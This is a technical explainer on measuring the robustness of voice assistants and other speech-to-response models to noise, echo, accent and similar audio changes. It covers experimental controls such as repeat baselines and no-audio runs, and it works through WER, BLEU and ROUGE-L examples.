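# Evaluation metrics for speech-to-response models under acoustic perturbation

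## What a robustness test of a voice model measures

A speech-to-response model takes spoken input and answers it in text or speech. Examples include voice assistants, automated telephone agents and the voice modes of chatbots. People use these systems in cars, in kitchens and over bad phone lines, so developers use robustness tests to measure how well a model still answers when the audio gets worse. The evaluator plays the model a clean recording of a request, then the same request with a controlled change to the audio (an acoustic perturbation), and compares the two answers with each other or with an answer approved in advance.

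### Two designs, and where noise gets in

Engineers build speech-to-response models in two main ways. In a *cascade*, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text language model answers it, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud if the user is to hear it. A *direct model* has no separate transcription step. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme for such models, in which a speech encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors or discrete tokens, an adapter maps these into the space where a language model represents text, and the language model generates its output. Both designs are on sale, and OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide offers developers either one, plus a third arrangement in which a voice model keeps the conversation going while a separate backend carries out the tasks.

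The form of the output also matters, because some direct models produce only text, while others produce text and speech together, which gives evaluators two answers to score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) transcribed the spoken answers of twelve models for *TELEVAL*, a benchmark of Chinese spoken interaction, and compared them with the same models' written answers. Agreement was above 90% for ten of the models but 31.61% for Mimo-Audio-Instruct. Transcription errors may account for part of that gap, but a score on this model's text is clearly weak evidence of what its users hear.

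In a cascade, noise acts on the recogniser, and the language model cannot go back to the audio. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks in Korean, "What was the calendar of the Qing dynasty?", and the system has a written passage that contains the answer. One misheard character turns "Qing dynasty" into "first dynasty", so the language model receives a fluent question about something else. Jung and Choi tried adding a note to the prompt that the question might contain transcription errors and that the model should infer the original intent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of three language models changed by less than 0.01, and the fourth model's scores fell by about 0.035.

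In a direct model, the same noise distorts the encoder's vectors, but the system doesn't have to settle on one spelling before it starts to answer, so in principle it can still use the surrounding context to work out the question. Jung and Choi found some support for this. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a direct model, outscored a cascade with roughly the same language model at every noise level. Its overlap with the correct answer was 0.850 on clean speech, compared with 0.813 for the cascade, and 0.630 under the heaviest noise, compared with 0.518.

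*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) reports the opposite result. For each of three open direct models, Billa built a matched cascade by pairing the recogniser Whisper with the language model used in that direct model. Billa also tested two other cascades for reference, and mixed babble, the sound of many people talking at once, into the speech. With babble as loud as the speech, the strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy across the tasks, while the direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of them. Billa also found the words of a transcript emerging in the hidden layers of two direct models, so these models may be direct in their architecture but still convert speech to text internally. Ultravox, one of the direct models, and its matched cascade both misrecognised "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and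 answered New York instead of Toronto.

The two papers differ in language, task, models and type of noise, and Jung and Choi tested only one direct model, so neither shows which design handles noise better. The kind of error can also differ. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a direct model under moderate noise identified the type of request correctly but replaced "rap" with "rock", an error that a test of request type alone would have missed.

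### What evaluators do to the audio

The table lists the main perturbations. Each one damages a different part of the signal, and a model can handle one and fail on another.

| Perturbation | What it alters | How an evaluator makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Covers the quieter parts of speech, consonants above all | Mixes in a recording of noise at a chosen level |
| Echo (reverberation) | Smears each sound into the next | Simulates a room, or applies the measured response of a real one |
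| Telephone compression | Removes high and very low frequencies, adds coding artefacts and gaps | Filters and re-encodes the audio, drops packets |
| Speed | Shortens or stretches sounds and pauses | Resamples or time-stretches the recording |
| Pitch | Raises or lowers the voice, with the timing unchanged | Shifts the frequencies |
| Accent | Changes vowels, consonants and rhythm, with the words unchanged | Records or synthesises another speaker |
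| Emotional tone | Changes melody, loudness and pace together | Has someone speak the sentence again, or synthesises it |
| Masked passage | Removes one stretch of speech entirely | Replaces an interval with silence or noise |

Unlike the other perturbations, accent and emotional tone can't be changed with a simple filter. The evaluator needs a new recording, which usually differs in other ways too. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test framework for voice agents, uses a different synthetic voice for each of its four non-native English accents, so a drop in score could come from the accent or from something else about the voice.

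*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested several speech recognisers on British speakers addressing a financial assistant. The average word error rate (roughly, the share of words the recogniser got wrong) was 6.0% on clean audio, 9.8% with echo, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line, 20.0% with overlapping speech and 28.6% in the hardest condition, which the paper labels "environment". Speeding up the audio can raise error rates as much as adding noise. On *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions in several English accents, OpenAI's Whisper had error rates between 14.8% and 26.0%, depending on the accent, when the audio was played at one and a half times normal speed, and between 14.7% and 22.5% in the noise condition, which the paper labels "-10dB".

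Perturbations also interact. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) blanked out spoken numbers to see what recognisers would write in the gap, and repeated the test with echo. The echo could carry traces of the missing number past the blanked interval, which made a correct guess harder to interpret.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Evaluators state the level of background noise as a signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

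$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

Here $P$ is power, the average of the squared sample values. When speech and noise have equal power, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the SNR is 0 dB. A positive SNR means the speech is stronger. At −20 dB the logarithm is −2 and the ratio is 0.01, so the noise has 100 times the power of the speech and 10 times its amplitude. The default in *EVA-Bench*, 15 dB, is a fairly mild test because the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise. Jung and Choi went down to −10 dB, where the noise has 10 times the power of the speech.

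To reach a target SNR, the evaluator scales the noise to the same root-mean-square amplitude (the square root of the power) as the speech, then multiplies it by $10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$. For an SNR of −20 dB, that factor is 10, so the noise has 10 times the amplitude of the speech.

Some benchmarks don't state the SNR, which makes their noise levels hard to compare with those of other benchmarks. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets the difficulty by the number of noise recordings added to the speech, from one to four. It gives a formula that would scale each recording to the same power as the speech, so one recording would give an SNR of 0 dB and four uncorrelated ones about −6 dB. But it then fixes the scaling factor at 1. Taken literally, this adds each recording at its original level, so the SNR would vary from item to item.

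The difficulty of a test depends on the type of noise as well as the SNR. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a benchmark of Mandarin conversation, tested models with two kinds of noise, both at −5 dB. GLM-4-Voice kept 91% of its clean score under white noise, a steady hiss, but only 74% under recorded background noise. Results at −5 dB from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### One correct transcript, many correct answers

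Scoring a transcript is simple in principle. The speaker said certain words in a certain order, and the transcript either matches them or does not. (Spelling and the writing of numbers cause some trouble, but an evaluator can standardise those.)

An answer has no single correct wording to compare it with. If a user asks for the longest river in South America, "The Amazon", "It's the Amazon River" and "That would be the Amazon, which rises in Peru" are all good answers, though the first and last share very few words. "The longest river in South America is the Orinoco" is wrong, even though it shares nearly every word with a correct answer. Grading gets harder as requests become more open-ended. For factual questions, Li and colleagues could list acceptable strings and count a response as correct if it contained any of them. For open conversation, they supplied reference answers only as examples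 of acceptable responses and had a language model grade the responses.

A model may word its answer differently even when it is given the same clean recording twice, so a difference between the clean and perturbed responses is not by itself evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

### When the answer should stay the same

Whether a change in the response is a fault depends on how the perturbation affected the request. An *invariance test* alters the audio in a way that should not change the correct response. If someone asks for the longest river in South America with traffic in the background, the answer is still the Amazon, and a model that switches to another river has failed.

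A *sensitivity test* alters the audio in a way that should change the response. Li and colleagues give the example of "You really thought of everything", which is a compliment when spoken happily and a complaint when spoken angrily, so a cheerful thank-you suits only the happy version. A model that gives the same reply to both recordings fails the test, although any measure of stability would give it a perfect score. *C3* (2025), a benchmark of complex spoken dialogue, notes that intonation is lost in transcription, so an ordinary cascade must fail if its recogniser writes the same transcript for both recordings.

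A single recording can call for both tests. In another example from Li and colleagues, the user asks the river question and coughs. The fact in the answer should stay the same, but the reply they consider suitable also expresses some concern about the cough. Whether an assistant ought to comment on a user's health is debatable, and they present their criteria as a diagnostic rather than a general rule of conduct. A perturbation can also call for a different kind of test as it gets stronger. Light noise over a request doesn't change the right answer, but once the noise makes the key word inaudible, the best response is probably to ask the user to repeat it.

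### Choosing what to measure

Evaluators can use three kinds of measure. Word-overlap scores, such as BLEU, ROUGE-L and word error rate, count the words or word sequences that two texts share. Measures of meaning estimate whether two texts have the same content, whatever the wording. Behavioural checks record what the model did, such as answering correctly, refusing, asking again or completing a task.

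The result of a robustness test can depend on the choice of task and metric. *RSA-Bench* tested Qwen3-Omni on several tasks with three overlaid outdoor noises. Accuracy on spoken arithmetic fell from 91% to 18%, while the score on questions about spoken passages, graded by a language model, fell only from 81% to 76%. Word error rate on transcription rose from 1.7% to 260%; the rate can exceed 100% because it counts added words as errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise damages reasoning more than perception. But the tasks themselves may explain part of the difference, because one misheard number makes the answer to a sum wrong however well the model reasons, while a model can miss several words of a passage and still answer a question about it.

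An evaluator cannot safely infer a model's behaviour from the accuracy of its transcript. *Mind the Accent Gap* compared recognisers' word error rates with how often the assistant then issued exactly the right command to its software. Across recognisers, more errors were strongly associated with fewer correct commands, with a correlation of −0.93. For Scottish speakers alone, the correlation was −0.29, largely because one recogniser's error rate rose sharply on that accent.

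Before choosing a metric, the evaluator has to decide which parts of a good response to the request should stay the same under a given change to the audio, and which should change.

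## Setting up the comparison between clean and altered speech

An evaluator can compare a model's response to perturbed speech with a reference answer to measure quality, with the model's response to clean speech to measure change, or with the original request to measure relevance. Each comparison misses some failures, and each can mislead an evaluator who doesn't know how much the model's responses vary when the input is the same, or how many of the questions it could answer without the audio.

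### What to compare the response with

Suppose a user asks for the longest river in South America, once in a quiet room and once beside a busy road. The table shows the result of each comparison for some pairs of responses.

| Clean response | Perturbed response | Against the reference answer | Against the clean response | Against the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Amazon | The Orinoco | Worse | Changed | Relevant |
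| The Orinoco | The Orinoco | Wrong both times | Unchanged | Relevant |
| The Orinoco | The Paraná | Wrong both times | Changed | Relevant |
| The Orinoco | The Amazon | Better | Changed | Relevant |
| The Amazon | North America's longest river is the Missouri | Worse | Changed | Off topic |

Comparison with the clean response gives full marks to a model that wrongly answers "Orinoco" both times, and it scores a correction the same as a new mistake. Comparison with the reference answer misses the switch from the Orinoco to the Paraná, because both are wrong. Comparison with the request detects the Missouri answer, where the model probably heard "North" for "South", but it accepts any wrong South American river. This comparison is most useful for open-ended requests that have no reference answer. It should use the words the user spoke rather than the system's transcript. The cascade that Jung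 and Choi tested misheard "Qing dynasty" as "first dynasty", and an answer about the first dynasty would have been fully relevant to that transcript.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave models written questions along with unrelated audio and counted how many answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got 79.15% of a set of arithmetic word problems right both with no audio and with five seconds of silence, but 10.2% of its answers flipped, necessarily half in each direction.

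In *IRAF*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of a spoken dialogue model while other people talked in the background. They transcribed the spoken replies and computed BLEU against written reference answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the version trained only on clean speech scored 0.66, a version trained with noisy data scored 12.74, and a version with an extra component for suppressing other voices scored 14.20. These scores rank the versions under noise, but measuring how much the noise lowered each score would also require testing each version on clean speech. The lowest-scoring version replied within 1.5 seconds of the user finishing in only 6.2% of cases, so its BLEU score may reflect missing or late replies more than bad ones.

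The consistency score in *AnchorPrompt* (2026) is the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which a model picks the same option for the clean and the perturbed audio, with refusal as an extra option. This works for mild noise, but at −20 dB the paper regards any answer as an unjustified guess, yet the score counts a model that sensibly declines to answer as inconsistent. *EchoDistill* (2026), which describes a method for training models to cope with noise, uses consistency only to monitor training and measures accuracy separately, because a model can be consistently wrong.

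Where reference answers exist, it makes sense to score both the clean and the perturbed response against them and to compare the two responses directly. The direct comparison adds almost no work once the responses are saved.

### The repeat baseline

A model can respond differently to the same recording, so a direct comparison of its responses to clean and altered speech must account for this variation. To measure it, the evaluator plays each clean recording at least twice and scores how similar the responses are. This repeat baseline is the similarity to expect if the perturbation has no effect.

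An invented example shows why it matters. It uses ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how many words two texts share in the same order. Model A scores 0.30 between two clean runs and 0.25 between a clean and a noisy run. Model B scores 0.95 and 0.60. Going by the clean-to-noisy scores alone, B looks far steadier, with 0.60 against 0.25. But the drop attributable to noise is

$$\text{drop} = \bar{s}_{\text{clean, clean}} - \bar{s}_{\text{clean, noisy}}$$

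where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity. For A the drop is 0.05 and for B it is 0.35. A rewords its answers every time, with or without noise, while B nearly repeats itself until the noise comes in.

A's small drop doesn't prove that it is robust, because even answers to unrelated questions share some words, and a score is unlikely to fall much below that level. If unrelated answers scored 0.15 on average, A's score could fall by about 0.15 and would have fallen by a third of that, while B's could fall by about 0.80 and would have fallen by about 44% of that. The two models would then look much more alike. An evaluator can measure this floor by scoring responses to different requests against each other. A baseline as low as A's also suggests that word overlap is the wrong measure for these answers.

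Running the model several times on both the clean and the noisy version of a request gives a better estimate of how much the noise changes its responses. Five responses to each version make 10 pairs of clean responses and 25 pairs with one clean and one noisy response. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) builds a general method on this idea. It compares repeated responses to the original input with repeated responses to the altered one to estimate the size of the shift and test whether chance could explain it.

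One baseline for the whole test set may not be enough, because some recordings produce much more variation between runs than others. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) transcribed some oral-history recordings repeatedly. The results varied little where the system was stable, but occasionally varied a great deal where it was unstable. For one model, the difference between two prompts was smaller than the variation between runs, so a single run of each could not have shown which was better.

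The noise is another source of variation, since two stretches of the same street recording can cover different words. *EchoDistill* checked for this by keeping 600 clean items fixed and drawing two new noise waveforms for each. On the speech items, its measured advantage over a standard training method was 0.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from −3.75 to 4.75, so there was no clear advantage.

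A drop larger than the repeat baseline shows that the alteration had an effect, but a harmless alteration might have had the same effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested this with written prompts. In 14 of 24 combinations of prompt change, task and model, the responses differed more than they did across repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. In 12 of those 14, the effect no longer stood out when compared with that of a harmless rewording. For audio, the harmless control could be a barely noticeable cut in volume. If that cut changes as many answers as light traffic noise does, the model is sensitive to small changes in general, and the result is little evidence of a problem specific to traffic noise.

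### Temperature and repeated runs

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a high temperature it often picks less probable tokens, while at zero it always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

Li, Lin and Lee found that answer flips under irrelevant audio rose sharply with temperature, and concluded that random sampling makes the audio more disruptive. Accuracy also fell more steeply with temperature when audio was present, which supports their conclusion. But two runs without any audio would also disagree more at a higher temperature, so part of the rise is probably ordinary variation. Separating the two effects would require repeated runs without audio at each temperature.

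Many evaluators set the temperature to zero to eliminate the variation. This reduces it but doesn't guarantee identical output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

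The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a sum. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size can affect this order. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and the model then generates every later token from different text. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the evaluator can't control on a hosted service. With software that keeps the order of addition the same for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

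Rerunning a model under identical settings can change its scores as well as its wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran several models with greedy decoding and identical settings on 6,596 wordings of arithmetic problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally in both directions, with no systematic shift in accuracy. A 2% flip rate under light noise could therefore occur even if the noise had no effect. The 10.2% flip rate under silence is well above that range, but this is only a rough comparison because the models and software differ.

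*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed makes sampling repeatable but doesn't remove differences caused by rounding and batching. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models may also update a model without changing its name, so it is safer to alternate clean and noisy runs than to do all the clean runs first and the noisy ones days later. The main test should use the product's temperature, since a model that responds consistently at temperature zero may vary more at the setting its users get.

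### A run without audio

Some benchmarks put the question or the answer options in writing and supply only part of the information as audio. A model may then guess the answer from the text, and no amount of noise will change it. To find out how often this happens, the evaluator runs the same items with the audio removed. (If the whole request is spoken and there is no written material, removing the audio leaves nothing to answer, and this control has no use.)

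Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, ran this control on eight audio-language models and three benchmarks of speech, music and other sounds. One question, about the source of a "moo" sound, can be answered without hearing the audio. The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice items. The last column, calculated here from the paper's figures, is the ratio of the two scores after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, about 25%, from each.

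| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 72% | 42% |

Foo and colleagues report that models keep 60–72% of their accuracy without audio. That is correct, but a good part of this accuracy comes from guessing, and how much is uncertain. López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, put chance on MMAR at 33.0% because many of its questions have only two options, though they also cut longer lists of options to four, which raises the figure. If chance is 33.0%, the models would keep only about 5% of their above-chance accuracy on MMAR.

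In a robustness test, the accuracy without audio works as a floor. On MMAU, audio contributes 24 points of the 68.6% average accuracy. If noise lowered that accuracy to 56.6%, it would remove half of audio's contribution, although the total score would fall by only about a sixth.

Foo and colleagues also cut the clips into two to five equal pieces and tested each piece separately. Between 22% and 30% of items needed audio, meaning that a model answered correctly with it and wrongly without it. Of those items, only 3.0–4.2% (about 1% of all items) needed more than one piece. A test that masks a passage may therefore leave a model enough audio to answer from. However, these results probably overstate how often one piece is enough, because an item counted as solvable from one piece if any piece led to the right answer. With five pieces and four options, independent random guesses would include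 a right answer 76% of the time.

López and colleagues ran the control differently, giving the written questions and options to separate text-only models. One of them, gemma-3-27B-it, scored 48.3% on MMAU, compared with 33.7% for SALMONN 13B, an older model that received the audio. A strong text model is useful for finding questions that can be answered without the audio, but the floor for a particular speech model is that model's own score without audio.

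Silent audio is a poor substitute for no audio. In experiments by Li, Lin and Lee, adding five seconds of silence lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on science questions from 78.8% to 76.3% and changed 15.7% of its answers. Foo and colleagues left out the audio for this reason.

### A run on the correct transcript

When a model answers a noisy request wrongly, it may have misrecognized the speech, or it may be unable to answer the question at all. Running the model on a correct written transcript helps to distinguish these cases. If the model also fails on the transcript, noise isn't needed to explain the error. If it succeeds on the transcript but fails on clean speech, it has trouble with spoken input in general. If, over repeated runs, it succeeds on both but fails on the noisy recording, the noise is the likely cause.

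*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on the same questions as correct text and as speech, and also tested a cascade that passed a recogniser's transcript to the language model. On a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy was 72.7% from text, 59.9% from speech and 67.4% from the recogniser's transcript. Most of the loss came from puzzles about who is lying in a chain of statements, where the model scored 89.6% from text and 52.0% from speech. Without the transcript run, an evaluator would not have known that the model could solve these puzzles.

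On a spoken general-knowledge test the order was different, with scores of 73.5% from text, 70.2% from speech and only 59.2% from the recogniser's transcript. Transcription errors are unlikely to explain this, since in a check of 200 items from each test the recogniser got 3.3% of words wrong on the general-knowledge questions and 4.7% on the puzzles. Hsu and colleagues point out that the cascade also changes how the question reaches the language model, for instance in how answer options are marked, so transcription errors alone can't explain the differences. An evaluator should therefore keep the prompt and option layout identical across runs.

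The errors of a cascade are easier to trace because its transcript can be read. Billa examined news items that both Ultravox and its matched cascade misclassified in the same topic-recognition test. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcription was correct, so the fault lay in the classification. In a test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, where dropping one "not" can reverse a review's meaning, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript.

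The evaluator can ask a direct model to transcribe the same recording as a separate task, though a model that transcribes a sentence correctly may still misinterpret it when answering. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) used this check before adding any noise, and removed recordings on which the tested model got 5% or more of the words wrong.

When the answer depends on tone of voice or background sound, a model's score on the correct transcript is not an upper limit on its score from speech. On a set of such questions, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher from speech than from text, partly because of acoustic cues and partly because of how it formatted its answers.

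### When the model answers in speech

To score a spoken answer with text measures, the evaluator has to transcribe it with a speech recogniser, which can introduce errors that lower the score, such as a misspelt name or a different spelling convention. The recogniser can also raise the score by correcting errors in the speech. *Assessing Evaluation Metrics for Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2021) found that recognisers corrected mispronounced words and even words spoken in the wrong order, which made the synthetic speech look better than it was.

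An evaluator can estimate the speech recogniser's errors by having people transcribe a sample of the spoken answers exactly as they hear them. Word error rate between the human and automatic transcripts shows how often the recogniser is wrong, but the effect on the final score matters more. If the evaluator scores 200 answers from both sets of transcripts and 6 verdicts differ, automatic transcription changes 3% of the verdicts. The sample should include answers to both clean and noisy requests. If the recogniser is equally inaccurate on both, much of the error cancels out when the evaluator compares them, but it won't if noise in the request makes the model's own speech less clear.

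If the model produces a text stream along with its speech, scoring that text avoids the recogniser, but the text isn't a fair substitute for the speech in every model. Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation*, tested Step-Audio-2-mini on spoken arithmetic. It got 75.3% right when it produced only text. When it also produced speech, accuracy was 32.5% in the text stream and 28.7% in the transcribed speech. The text stream was a fairly good guide to the speech, but a text-only test would have greatly overstated the accuracy of a voice assistant built on this model.

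Tan and colleagues then trained the model to improve the text it writes while speaking. Accuracy rose to 58.9% in the text stream but reached only 36.2% in the transcribed speech, so after training the text stream was no longer a good guide to spoken accuracy. The gap includes both the recogniser's mistakes and the model's failures to say what it had written, and only listening to the recordings can separate them. *Stream RAG* (2025) found lower accuracy with speech output than with text output. Even models that wrote a text answer first made errors mainly on uncommon names, which recognisers are also likely to misspell, so names need particular attention.

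The text stream is the better choice for measuring what the model understood, or when no good recogniser exists for the language. Measuring what users hear requires scoring the speech itself, unless a sample has shown that the text and speech agree in both clean and noisy conditions. Even a perfect transcript can miss features of the audio. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), in which most tests scored only the text of spoken answers, lists background noises, sound effects and an unexpected voice as examples.

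### What to log

The SNR alone isn't enough to recreate a test. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* reports that the same SNR led to very different transcription errors depending on the speech, the noise and the model, and its experiments kept the speech, noise and room echo fixed while changing only the SNR. Software versions matter as well. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* had to leave one model out of its repeat baseline because the original answers came from a different version of the inference software. For each response, the evaluator should keep:

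- the clean recording, the noise recording and its starting point, any room response, the SNR, and the altered audio file itself
- the full prompt, including answer options, and whether the model received speech, silence or no audio
- the model version, the date and time, the temperature and other sampling settings, the seed, and any system fingerprint that the provider supplies
- the version of the inference software and the batch size, if the evaluator runs the model
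- the spoken answer, the text stream, the transcript and the recogniser's version
- the run number, the response time, and any failure, including empty and late replies

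## Computing word error rate, BLEU and ROUGE-L on responses

Of the three main word-overlap scores, word error rate comes from speech recognition, BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation; none was designed for conversation. Each compares a response with a reference text, which can be a reference answer or the model's own response to the clean audio.

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take this tablet with food?" On the clean recording the model answers, "Yes, you can take it with food." On one noisy recording it answers, "No, you cannot take it with food", and on another, "Sure, have it alongside a meal." The first noisy response contradicts the clean one, and the second paraphrases it. If case and punctuation are ignored, the clean response and the contradiction each have seven words, and the paraphrase has six.

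### Word error rate

Word error rate is the smallest number of word edits that turns the reference text into the response, divided by the length of the reference text:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference text. To find the smallest number of edits, software fills in a table in which $d(i,j)$ is the cost of turning the first $i$ reference words into the first $j$ response words:

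$$d(i,j) = \min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[r_i \neq h_j]\,\}$$

The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The bracket is 1 if reference word $r_i$ differs from response word $h_j$, and 0 otherwise.

The contradiction differs from the clean response by two substitutions, "yes" to "no" and "can" to "cannot", so its word error rate is 2/7, or 0.29. The paraphrase shares only the word "it" with the clean response. Changing the four words before "it" into two takes four edits, and changing the two words after it into three takes three more, so the rate is 7/7, or 1.00.

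Extra words can push the word error rate far above 1, so a correct but wordy response can score worse than a wrong answer or an empty one. If the reference answer is "The Amazon", the correct response "That would be the Amazon, which rises in Peru" has seven insertions against two reference words, a rate of 3.5. The wrong answer "The Orinoco" has one substitution, a rate of 0.5. An empty response always has a rate of 1 because every reference word counts as a deletion.

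For a whole test set, evaluators normally divide total edits by total reference words. Averaging the items' separate rates instead gives items with short references much more influence. The long Amazon answer and the contradiction about food have a pooled rate of 9/9, or 1.00, but their separate rates average 1.89.

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judgement of machine translations. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words, and asks what share of the response's n-grams also occur in the reference text:

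$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\mathrm{count}_{\text{response}}(g),\ \mathrm{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \mathrm{count}_{\text{response}}(g)}$$

BLEU credits a word at most as many times as it appears in the reference text. This limit, called clipping, prevents a response from scoring well by repeating a word. If the reference text contains "food" once, "food food food" gets credit for one match out of three.

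The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for one to four words and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the response and $r$ is the length of the reference text. The penalty is there because leaving words out doesn't lower precision. For example, a response containing only "food" would have perfect one-word precision.

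| Length of sequence | Matches in the contradiction | Matches in the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| 2 words | 3 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 words | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 4 words | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

For the contradiction, the product of the four precisions is 1/28 and its fourth root is 0.43. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is 0.43. All of the matches longer than one word come from "take it with food". The paraphrase scores 0 because one zero precision makes the geometric mean zero. Some software multiplies BLEU by 100, so 0.43 and 43 can be the same result.

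### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of scores that Lin published in 2004 for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it contains $L$ words, the response $m$ and the reference text $n$, then

$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

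Precision $P$ falls when the response adds words, and recall $R$ falls when it omits reference words. With $\beta = 1$ the two count equally and the formula reduces to $2L/(m+n)$. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall.

The contradiction and the clean response share the five words "you take it with food", so the score is 10/14, or 0.71. The paraphrase shares only one word with the clean response and scores 2/13, or 0.15.

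The next table adds two more correct responses and an empty one. Lower word error rates and higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores are better.

| Response, compared with "Yes, you can take it with food" | Word error rate | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, you cannot take it with food. | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Sure, have it alongside a meal. | 1.00 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Yes, you can take it with food, and a glass of water may help too. | 1.14 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
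| Yes, you can. | 0.57 | 0 | 0.60 |
| (no answer) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The contradiction gets the best score in every column, better even than the response that contains the entire clean response and adds a remark about water. All three formulas give every word the same weight, so they penalize replacing "can" with "cannot" no more than replacing "food" with "meal".

Word error rate and BLEU also depend on which text is the reference. The choice is obvious in a test against reference answers, but a repeat baseline compares two clean runs, and either could be the reference. With the longer response about water as the reference and the clean response as the candidate, word error rate drops from 1.14 to 0.53 and BLEU-4 from 0.40 to 0.32, while ROUGE-L with $\beta = 1$ stays at 0.64. An evaluator who uses word error rate or BLEU for a repeat baseline should compute it in both directions and average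 the two scores.

### Settings that change the numbers

Software first splits each text into tokens, and may also lowercase it, remove punctuation or expand contractions. These steps can affect the score as much as the wording of the response does. If the software splits only at spaces and leaves punctuation attached to the words, then "Yes you can take it with food", with no comma or full stop, differs from the clean response in two of seven tokens. Its word error rate is 0.29, the same as that of the contradiction. This is a risk when one text comes from a model's text stream and the other from a speech recogniser that punctuates differently.

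The table shows what some common settings do to the contradiction and the paraphrase.

| Setting | Score | Contradiction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and punctuation ignored, no smoothing | BLEU-4 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Punctuation marks counted as tokens | BLEU-4 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Smoothing that halves at each zero | BLEU-4 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Smoothing that adds one to the counts | BLEU-4 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
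| Case and punctuation ignored | ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| "Cannot" split into "can not" | ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Second reference, "Sure, you can have it with a meal" | ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Differences in tokenisation also make published scores hard to compare. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, between commonly used configurations, mostly because researchers had tokenised and normalised the reference texts differently. Post wrote SacreBLEU to fix this by processing the references itself, so the practical guide *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020) recommends giving the program finished output and untouched references. Because written Chinese has no spaces between words, evaluators often calculate character error rate instead of word error rate.

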